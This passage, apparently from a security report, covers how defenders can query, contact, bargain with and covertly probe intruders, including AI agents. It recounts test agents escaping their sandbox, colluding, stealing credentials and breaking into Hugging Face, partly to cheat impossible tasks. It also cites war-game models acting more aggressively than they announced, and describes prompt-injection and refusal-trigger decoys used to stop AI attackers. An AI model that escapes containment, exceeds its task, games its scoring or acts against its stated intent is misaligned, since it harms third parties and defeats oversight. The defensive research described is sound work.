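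Each reaction has at least one harmless and one hostile explanation:

| Reaction | If harmless | If hostile | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof that covers the activity | An authorised tester or a known agent | A thief with a stolen key | Allow it and keep logging |
| Valid proof that doesn't cover the activity | A faulty script or a stray agent | A thief using a real account | Suspend the session and ask the account's owner |
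| Refusal or invalid proof | An expired key or old software | A thief without the right key | Contain and refer to a person |
| No answer, activity continues | A script, an unseen message, or an agent finishing its task | A thief ignoring the message | Contain when the deadline passes |
| Activity stops | An agent that obeyed, or a job that had finished | An intruder switching to another account | Keep the data protected and watch for similar activity |

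An actor that continues after a warning may be authorised, such as an approved agent running on GPT-4o. The owner can mistake authorised agents for adversaries less often by listing approved agents beforehand, testing the warning on them, and repeating the test whenever a supplier changes an agent's model.

The defender could also end the agent's session and display "deny" when it tries to log in again. The agent would then be asked to stay out rather than to stop, and most of the tested models obeyed requests to stay out more often. Nobody has tested this on an agent with unfinished work. Such an agent might obey less readily than the agents in the disk-space trial, which had not yet started their work.

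An agent's withdrawal is also weak evidence that its controller is harmless. A thief might be using a commercial language model that respects notices to leave, so the agent could withdraw against the thief's wishes. The copying would stop, but the thief would still have the password.

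## Contacting whoever controls the actor

The person or company running an agent can end its session even if the agent ignores every message. If the actor is a faulty script, only its controller can answer. But a defender usually sees only an account, an internet address or a rented server, and has to work out from these whom to contact.

| Contact | What they can do | What they need from the defender |
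|---|---|---|
| Controller | End the run, explain it and look for other copies of the agent | Times, addresses and account names to compare with their own logs |
| Owner of the account in use | Confirm or deny the activity and change the password | The action and when it happened |
| Hosting company | Shut down the rented server | The server's address, exact times and log entries |
| AI provider | Suspend the customer's access to the model | Enough of the agent's text or timing to find the customer |
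| National response team | Find the right contact, at home or abroad | A summary of the incident and its urgency |
| Government | Investigate, or raise the matter with another state | Evidence that links the activity to a country |

An AI provider can help only if the agent runs on the provider's service. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run. A provider can act faster if it already has permission to suspend agents, as Baldoni proposes.

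### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to have no internet access, but they got out through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the internal store from which they fetched software packages.

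METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat.

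The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. The company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Neither account suggests that the agents set out to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

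Most of the dates and times below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a scan of its internal network to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of Artifactory, and takes it offline |
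| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal its configuration |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
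| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that software using a language model to sort security alerts detected the intrusion by linking several signals. According to noze, several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts' severity was not raised as it should have been. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen during the attack.

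The company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. When it published its disclosure, it knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but did not know which model the system used.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. The alert on 19 July led to an investigation by OpenAI of its own test agents, but OpenAI still saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the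 intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. By then, seven days had passed since the last recorded action.

OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own cloud and gained full control of one of its machines. During the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then blocked all ExploitGym runs. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July.

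### What earlier contact could have changed

The public record does not show whether anyone tried to reach the agents or their controller during the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure lists what its staff did and includes no such attempt. OpenAI (2026) says in its first public statement that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two teams connected. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response. Someone may have tried without either company recording it.

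A call to OpenAI on 11 July might have shortened the attack by a day or two, since OpenAI could stop all the agents, but this is an inference. Hugging Face would have needed a reason to call, such as the Artifactory server's name in its logs, and it is unclear from the published accounts when it found that name.

OpenAI would also have needed to recognise the problem. Its staff had traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June and decided the test could continue. If Hugging Face had asked only whether OpenAI was running a security test, OpenAI could have answered yes, which would have been true but misleading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is its own estimate,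 made afterwards.

The companies did not find the connection during their contact on 17 July, but found it on 20 July by comparing specific credentials. A defender's message should therefore include details that the recipient can search for, such as server names, addresses, exact times and account names. It should identify a stolen credential without including the secret itself, in case the message reaches the wrong person.

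Hugging Face could also have contacted parties other than OpenAI. The agents had published files using access tokens stolen from other people. If Hugging Face had found an upload suspicious, asking the token's owner about it might have exposed the theft. The agents also worked from an application hosted by the cloud company Modal, which says that a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Modal might have been able to shut the application down without knowing who was using it. That would probably have slowed the agents rather than stopped them, because they also sent traffic through several public web services.

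Messaging the agents looks less promising. They exchanged commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's platform, so the company could in principle have left a notice there. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so a notice telling them this might have made little difference. Persuading one of the roughly 700 agents to leave would also not have committed the others to leaving.

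### When the controller learns late

A controller may not know that its agents have attacked anyone. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the public disclosure, though Anthropic may have told the organisations sooner.

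One of the models, Mythos 5, also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems would have had little reason to call Anthropic. Reporting the package to PyPI would have been more useful, because PyPI can remove it for everyone without knowing who made it.

### Checking with authorised testers

A company that hires security testers can make the check simple. Before the test, it names a contact who knows the test plan and can reach the testers at any hour. When the defender sees suspicious activity, it can then proceed as follows:

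1. Send the contact the time, account, machine and action, using details from the contract and not from the suspected tester.
2. Have the contact compare these with the testers' log, calling them if necessary.
3. Ask whether the testers did this particular thing, and whether the plan allows it.
4. Resume normal monitoring if both answers are yes, and contain the activity if either is no or the contact doesn't know.

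The company should ask about each action separately, because a real attacker may break in during the test. The last question in step 3 matters because a genuine test can still go beyond its limits. OpenAI's staff correctly identified the activity on 27 June as part of their own test, but that didn't mean the agents were staying within its limits.

The contact also needs the authority to approve the test. In 2019, a sheriff in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, and they had a letter to prove it, but the sheriff disputed the state's right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. Similar confusion can arise on a network if a company approves a test of a system that belongs to its supplier.

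### Good-faith researchers

Some people look for security flaws without a contract and report what they find. Many companies publish a disclosure policy that tells these researchers which systems they may test and where to send reports. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith research. The department's policy covers work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security.

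A defender can compare someone's behaviour with the company's policy, since it can't observe their purpose. A careful researcher stops once they have shown that a flaw exists, takes as little data as possible and reports it promptly. Reading one customer record may be enough to prove the flaw, so copying a million does not look like good-faith research, whatever the person says.

Some disclosure programmes ask researchers to put their username in each web request. An attacker can copy a username, so the defender should check with the programme, use the contact details on file to ask the researcher whether the requests are theirs, and search the company's security inbox for a matching report. It can suspend the session before making these checks.

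### Abuse contacts and response teams

When the source of an attack is an unfamiliar address, the owner's staff or the defender can find a contact in public records. The usual steps are:

1. Look up the address in the registry that assigned it. The record normally names the network's operator and an email address for reporting abuse.
2. If the address belongs to an organisation's website, look for its security.txt file. This is a short text file in a standard place on the site, and the 2022 standard requires it to give a security contact and an expiry date.
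3. Send the relevant log entries, with the time zone, the addresses involved, the action requested and a case number.
4. If the matter is urgent or nobody replies, contact the national response team. FIRST, an international association of such teams, publishes a directory of its members.

An organisation publishes a security.txt file to receive reports of flaws in its own systems. The file therefore suits cases where an attacker has hijacked one of those systems, since the owner is a victim too.

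The best evidence on response times comes from an experiment by Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore, published in 2012. They sent reports about some websites that were spreading malware and compared them with similar sites they didn't report. After one day, 32% of the sites in detailed reports were clean, compared with 13% of the unreported sites. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Reports with few details worked about as well as no report.

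Frank Li, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues reached a similar result in 2016, when they notified thousands of organisations about weaknesses in their networks. Sending a detailed message directly to the network's listed contact worked best, ahead of going through national response teams. Even so, most of the organisations took no action.

Neither study involved an attack in progress, and recipients might respond faster to one. But only a third of sites were clean after a day, so a defender should not delay containment while waiting for a reply from an abuse address. Reporting the abuse can still help afterwards, by getting a server removed that the attacker might use again.

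### Emergency contacts at AI providers

An AI provider may be able to stop an agent faster than a hosting company can, because it can suspend the account that pays for the model. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring finds worrying behaviour in its own models, with the most serious alerts going to someone on call at any hour. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If OpenAI meets both targets, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of being flagged.

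These targets cover alerts inside OpenAI. A victim outside the company would need an emergency contact who could start the same process, and the provider would need to check that the request was genuine. Otherwise, anyone could have a competitor's agent suspended by reporting a fake attack.

In the earlier example, a thief did $2,000 of harm a minute, and waiting stopped being worthwhile after about 37 minutes. An hour is therefore too long for that defender to wait unless it contains the thief first. If containment cuts the harm by 90%, the limit rises to about six hours, ignoring the cost of containment. The five and a half hours that OpenAI took on 19 July would fall just within that limit.

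Hugging Face's experience is another reason to make arrangements with AI providers beforehand. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. Such an agreement could also name an emergency contact and specify what evidence the provider needs before it suspends a customer.

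### Channels between governments

Governments have more legal power than companies, but a warning takes longer to pass through them. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, yet the two companies' security teams found the connection themselves four days later by talking to each other. Both companies are based in the United States, and finding a controller in a less friendly country would probably have taken longer.

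The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires each member state to keep a contact point available at all hours to help other members preserve evidence and trace suspects. China is not a member, so an American investigator can't use this network to reach Chinese authorities.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a separate channel with China for AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* describes the wider talks that include this channel. The channel is too new to have a record of response times.

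A company's defender would have to go through its own government to use such a channel. In a case like Hugging Face's, but with a Chinese laboratory instead of OpenAI, the American government would first need enough evidence to raise the matter. The Chinese government would then have to find the laboratory and tell it to stop its agents. A person would have to decide at each step, so the defender would need to contain the intrusion long before any reply arrived.

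The channel might be more useful for preventing retaliation. If a government quickly learns that an attack came from a misconfigured test, it has less reason to treat the attack as a deliberate act by another state. It would still want evidence, because a state that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation. Test logs from the laboratory and proof that the laboratory had stopped the agents would help.

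## Bargaining with an intruder

A defender that has reached an actor or its controller could go beyond asking questions and offer a deal. A query needs only an answer that someone can check. A bargain needs more:

- something that each side wants and the other can give
- a threat or promise that the other side believes
- a way to see whether each side has done its part

A supplier whose AI agent has strayed into customer records meets these conditions fairly well. The company wants the copying to stop, the supplier wants to keep its access, and both can see what happens next. A thief, by contrast, wants the data itself, which the company can't offer.

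### Threats that the other side believes

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat works only if the other side expects you to carry it out. But if you have to carry it out, it has already failed, and doing so may hurt you more than backing down.

Suppose the supplier's agent shares a connection with the payroll service that the supplier runs for the company, so the defender can't block one without the other. The defender tells the supplier to stop the agent or lose the connection. If the agent carries on, the company expects to lose $50,000. Stopping the agent would cost the supplier $10,000 in unfinished work, and losing the connection would cost it $40,000. Both sides know these figures.

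Game theorists solve this kind of problem by starting from the last move, a method called backward induction. If the supplier refuses, the defender must either close the connection or accept the $50,000 loss.

| Company's cost of closing the connection | Defender's best move after a refusal | Supplier's best reply to the threat | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Close it | Stop the agent | None |
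| $80,000 | Leave it open | Carry on | $50,000 |

If closing the connection costs the company $80,000, the threat to close it is a bluff, and the supplier knows it. Schelling's remedy is commitment, or giving up the ability to back down. The owner could program the defender to close the connection at the deadline, with no override, and show the supplier the rule. The supplier would then stop the agent. However, if nobody at the supplier reads the message, the company pays $80,000 to prevent a $50,000 loss. The commitment is worth making only if the supplier complies more than 37.5% of the time. It also conflicts with the usual advice to keep every response easy to undo, since a supplier that expects someone to reverse the closure in the morning has less to fear.

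Schelling also noticed that every threat contains a promise not to act if the other side complies. A defender can't make that promise to a thief, because it will close the stolen account whether or not the thief stops copying. The thief therefore gains nothing by stopping.

### Why talk is cheap

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled one side that knows a fact and sends a message about it, and another side that acts on the message. Sending a message has no direct effect on either side's payoff. Crawford and Sobel proved that messages become vaguer as the two sides' interests move apart, until they carry no information.

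Suppose the supplier's contact knows what share of the database the agent copied, and would like the defender to believe a figure ten percentage points below the truth. The defender can't trust an exact figure, because the contact would always shade it. The contact can still credibly say whether the share was above or below 70%. If the contact wanted to understate it by 25 points or more, the defender would learn nothing. (These figures assume that every share is equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the error.)

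A thief wants the defender to believe that all is well whether or not it is, so a thief's reassurance is no evidence. A supplier can make its reassurance more credible by signing a statement that the company could use in court, because lying would then be expensive.

### What ransomware negotiations show

The best records of bargaining with intruders come from ransomware cases, in which gangs encrypt or steal a victim's data and demand money. In these cases the intruder makes the threat and the victim decides whether to concede, which is the reverse of a defensive agent threatening an intruder with countermeasures.

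In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit, a gang that lends its software to affiliates for a share of the ransom, and published the database behind its control panel. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found 208 negotiation chats in the database, many with no messages from the victim. Compass Security's *LockBit Breach* (2025) counts 16 payments, or 8% of all the chats and about 17% of the 97 in which the victim made contact. Techzine's *Leaked LockBit chats reveal how professional ransomware group operates* reports another firm's count of 18. Opening demands ranged from $2,000 to $2 million, and some victims negotiated discounts of up to 80%.

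The affiliates had often read the stolen files before naming a price. Castaño and colleagues describe affiliates citing victims' own insurance contracts and bank statements to show that the victims could pay. An intruder could likewise find the file that lists the concessions a defender may make and hold out for the largest.

A large discount may only mean that the first price was inflated. In the discussion paper *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks recorded by police and an incident-response firm, and 237 transcripts involving 23 gangs. Victims were more likely to pay after a high demand and a big discount than after a low fixed price. The researchers attributed this to selection, because gangs haggle with victims who have more money, and the victims who keep talking are the ones most inclined to pay. Haggling also does not always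 lower the price. In a Sophos survey covered by Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026), just over half of the large companies that reported both the first demand and the payment paid less than the demand, but one in five paid more.

Delay seems to favour the victim. Longer negotiations were associated with fewer payments in the data that Meurs and colleagues studied, and they note that gangs rarely carry out their threat to double the price after 48 hours. A victim with good backups can both wait and refuse to pay, so the delay itself may not cause the difference. Delay helps a defender less while the intrusion is still under way.

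Gangs keep some promises better than others. A victim who buys a decryption key can test it immediately. Meurs and colleagues found that 2.5% of paying victims never received a key and 6.7% received one that was late, partial or unusable at first. Compass found that every LockBit victim who paid got the decryption tool, although Castaño and colleagues found chats in which victims complained that their files stayed locked.

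Nobody can test a promise to delete stolen data, because the gang could have kept another copy. When police seized LockBit's servers in 2024, they found that the gang had not intentionally deleted any victim's data since 2022, according to a review of late 2025, Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*. Three cases from 2026 went wrong in different ways:

- **Klue**, a software company, was the target of a data theft in June. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes how, after someone reportedly paid for deletion, a second gang turned out to hold samples of the data.
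- **MIP Holdings**, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the gang then began trying to extort MIP's clients.
- **Silent Ransom Group** lost control of its own chat logs, which identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret, as Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) recounts.

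Meurs and colleagues found no evidence that repeat extortion is common. But a victim learns about a hidden copy only if someone uses it, so the study's data can't show how often gangs keep one.

### Who pays, and who may

Coveware, a Veeam company that handles extortion cases for victims, saw 85% of its clients pay at the start of 2019. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) puts the figure at 19% for the second quarter of 2026, and at 15% where the gang had only stolen data. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter.

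Other sources give higher figures because they count different victims. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Sophos's survey (2026) found that 48% paid, but it counted only victims whose data the attackers had encrypted.

The law also restricts ransom payments. The US Treasury can penalise a company for paying someone under sanctions even if the company didn't know who it was paying. A defender would struggle to be sure who it was paying. In one LockBit chat, the victim had been hacked by an affiliate of a different gang, RansomHub, who had since moved to LockBit and taken the data along. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. North Carolina already bars state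 agencies and local governments from paying, and even from communicating with an attacker who has encrypted their data and offers to unlock it for money, so a defender working for a city there could break the law by sending its first message.

### Language models as negotiators

Most of the evidence on language models as negotiators comes from buying and selling. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings without a person approving each deal. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. An owner who picks a small model for speed therefore risks being out-negotiated by an intruder using a stronger one.

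*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and language models bargaining under the same conditions. People adjusted to the other side's position, while the models tended to start at an extreme and aim for a fixed point regardless of their bargaining power. Such a model might demand too much from a supplier ready to cooperate.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did well, but some agents tried prompt injection. A defensive agent that negotiates with an intruder has to read the intruder's messages, which exposes it to prompt injection too.

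An owner can limit the damage by not letting the model set the terms. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), nine language models made offers in a simulated market, and separate software enforced limits on those offers. Each call to a model could take up to 90 seconds. At the earlier example's higher rate of harm, $20,000 a minute, a 90-second wait without containment would cost $30,000.

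### Whether models back down

A defender that bargains may also make threats, and researchers have used simulated international crises to study how language models handle threats. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), each of five models played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. One of the three starting scenarios was a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often unpredictably, but they date from 2023 or earlier.

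*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 games between newer models, totaling 329 turns. Each model led a nuclear-armed state. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced the move it intended to make, and then secretly chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both players moved at once. In 12 games, the models faced a deadline.

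| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude reliably did what it had announced when little was at stake, but in the middle of the escalation range, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced.

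We can infer little from these results about how often a network defender would escalate. Payne's models played national leaders, in some scenarios with allies who might desert them if they backed down, and every game ended with a winner. A defender doesn't have to beat a supplier, and it loses little by restoring an account. Its owner can also remove dangerous options, whereas Payne deliberately left them in. The percentages are also rough because they come from only 21 games.

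Two findings are still relevant. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline, and defenders usually work under time pressure. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. The gap between words and actions matters more, because a defender that does something harsher than it threatened gives a harmless controller no reason to trust its next message. An owner can close this gap by having the model write the warning and fixed code carry out exactly the response the warning named. The defender should threaten only responses its owner has already approved, so that it never has to bluff.

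### Concessions a defender could make alone

A defender could safely offer a concession without human involvement if it can withdraw the concession at once and the owner would lose little even if the intruder turned out to be a thief.

| Concession | Without a human? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a deadline once while the actor is contained | Yes | The cost is small, though repeated extensions would reward stalling |
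| Restore access to the billing tables only, once the account's owner confirms the job | Yes | The defender can suspend it again in seconds |
| Raise a rate limit in steps | Yes | Each step risks only a little more data |
| Leave a supplier's connection open if its agent stops | Yes, if the rest of the traffic is normal | The defender can see whether the agent has stopped |
| Restore full access in return for a promise to delete copies | No | The defender can't check the promise |
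| Promise not to sue or tell the police | No | The promise could bind the company and may be unlawful |
| Pay money | No | The recipient may be under sanctions, and nobody can reverse the payment |

The intruder should go first, even when the defender is permitted to make the concession. Schelling suggested dividing a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side risks much at any step. The defender could wait until the supplier's agent has stopped, restore the billing tables, and watch for an hour before raising the rate limit. People at the two companies would then have to decide what happens to the records the agent had already copied.

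## Covert probes and planted messages

A defender can't bargain with an actor that doesn't answer, but can still probe it covertly. The simplest probe is a decoy, such as a file of fake passwords. A defender can also plant text for an adversary's language model to read, either to identify the model or to stop it.

### Decoys as a test of intent

Any login to a honeypot is suspicious, and so is any attempt to use a honeytoken, which is a fake password or key that opens nothing. The defender gets an alert when someone tries it.

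Reading a honeytoken is much weaker evidence of hostility than using it. A backup program or virus scanner reads every file in a folder, including the fake ones, but has no reason to try the passwords inside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of hostile actors and 0.1% of harmless actors would try a fake password. Trying it then multiplies the odds of hostility by 600, compared with 4.75 for silence in the earlier example. If an alarm has put the probability of hostility at 9%, trying the password raises it to 98%, while silence raises it only to 32%. An actor that doesn't try the password still has about a 4% chance of being hostile.

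A honeytoken can't distinguish a thief from a hired security tester, who would also try the planted password. It may also mislead the defender about a stray AI agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's access tokens, although they apparently didn't set out to do damage. A honeytoken shows what an actor is willing to do, but the defender may still have to ask someone why the actor did it.

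Decoys can also give the defender time to query an attacker before taking countermeasures. In *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?*, Hajdari describes a May 2026 study by Tracebit, a security firm that sells decoys. Ten AI models attacked a fake company network 951 times. In 95.9% of attempts, a decoy raised an alert before the attacker gained administrator access, and the median warning time was eight minutes. A five-minute query would fit within the median warning time, but half the warnings were shorter than that, and some may have been too short for the query.

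### Identifying the model behind an attack

In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a honeypot to detect AI attackers. The honeypot's replies contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow and a person would probably ignore. The researchers also timed the attackers' responses, since a model usually answers faster than a person can type.

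Hidden instructions now work badly for this purpose. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had five models attack a fake service that offered credentials. One version required every client to name its model during connection setup, as if this were part of the protocol, and agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs. Two other versions used a widely known form of prompt injection to ask for the same information, and agents gave their true model name in none of 30 runs.

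The full system, called Shibboleth, also requires the attacking agent to submit short texts, such as a log entry for the planned change, before the fake service releases a credential. Shibboleth accepts the first plausible model name the agent gives, ignoring names that agents often borrow from older models. If the agent gives no such name, Shibboleth compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. The full system identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two fake services. Using writing style alone, it was right in about 45% of runs on one service and 54% on the other.

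A separate service identifies the harness, the software that runs the model's commands. For example, it delays a reply for 150 seconds and records when the harness stops waiting. It correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

An attacker can tell its agent to give a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues did this with six models, the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of a classifier based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. But the classifier already had samples from the same models, harnesses and kinds of attack, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

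A defender who knows the model knows which AI provider to call, and perhaps whether the agent is likely to obey a notice to leave, but not who controls the agent. All the agents in these experiments had orders to attack, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well Shibboleth would tell a person from a model, or a thief's agent from a supplier's.

### Planted text that stops a model

Mantis, an early tool for disrupting AI attackers, waits for an actor to exploit a decoy before sending any planted text. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) argue for waiting because exploiting the decoy is evidence of malicious intent and because an agent that has just made progress is easier to mislead. The strength of that evidence depends on the decoy. Few harmless visitors would break through Mantis's decoy login page, but a curious, harmless agent might well log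 in to its decoy file server, which requires no password.

Mantis can then lead the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, where the agent uses up time and money. It can also trick the agent into running code on the attacker's machine, which raises the legal problems of acting on other people's systems. The researchers report that Mantis was over 95% effective, but they tested it against 2024 OpenAI models attacking three very easy practice machines.

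A later toolkit, CHeaT, relies less on planted instructions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes its 15 techniques for hiding real assets, exposing AI attackers with honeytokens and trapping them in loops. Most of the techniques exploit other weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory. In the paper's tests, CHeaT protected all 11 practice machines.

AutoGuard is a planted message meant to make an agent halt partway through a harmful task. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, had language models write candidate messages, then selected the one that stopped the widest range of agents in training. The chosen text leads an agent to conclude that its task is illegitimate. The paper's revised version compares AutoGuard with three alternatives on 550 attack prompts, which told agents, for example, to collect personal data or look for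 weaknesses in a website. The message appeared on the second page each agent opened.

| Message on the page | Malicious runs halted at once (average) | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten prompt injection | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Plain legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

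The halt rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the task before seeing the message. AutoGuard barely beat the handwritten text on average, but it did less damage to harmless agents.

The plain legal notice, the only openly worded message in the comparison, did about half as well as AutoGuard on average, but its results varied widely between models. It halted 73% of runs by an ordinary GPT-5.2 agent, 3% by Google's Gemma 4 and 0.2% by a model with its safety training removed. A legal notice seems to work only on models that already tend to respect the law, whereas AutoGuard halted 39% of runs by the model without safety training.

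The last column shows damage only if the owner wants the agents there. A shop that welcomes customers' shopping agents could lose most of the business they bring by displaying AutoGuard's message, the handwritten injection or the legal notice. But a supplier's agent that has strayed into customer records should stop. An agent that carries on after the notice is more likely to be hostile, at least if it runs on a model like GPT-5.2, because harmless agents almost always failed to finish.

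These figures come from single runs in which the agent always received the message. Outside a laboratory, an agent may never open the page containing the message. Lee and colleagues recorded whether agents stopped, but not how much harm this prevented.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) instead uses text about subjects that a model or its provider refuses to handle. Tracebit hid a short piece of such text in one decoy secret in a simulated company cloud account with about 300 resources. When an agent read the secret, the refusal was supposed to end its run. Text about dangerous biology worked best on Western models, and text about Chinese politics worked best on Chinese models running on Chinese providers' services.

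Five models made 152 attack runs, some with the decoy and some without. With the decoy, full compromise, meaning administrator access and persistent access, fell from 36% of runs to 1%. Administrator access fell from 57% to 5%, and the share of runs completing at least one of ten attack paths fell from 91% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Kimi K2.6 was harder to stop, completing at least one attack path in 22% of runs with the decoy.

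Tracebit ran these tests itself, on a feature it sells. The comparison runs had no decoys, so the results don't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy, although an ordinary fake secret seems unlikely to stop an agent by itself. Tracebit had not tested OpenAI's models or models without safety training. If an attacker runs an open-weight model with its refusals removed, the text would have no provider's filter or model refusal to trigger.

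The text could also stop the defender's own AI. Hugging Face's staff found that commercial models refused to analyse logs containing attack commands, and models might also refuse a log containing Tracebit's text. Tracebit suggests choosing text that targets models the defender doesn't use. It also argues that an agent fixing a particular fault will read only the secret it needs, while an attacker will read them all. A stray agent that explores widely would behave more like the attacker.

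### Moving the attacker to a decoy

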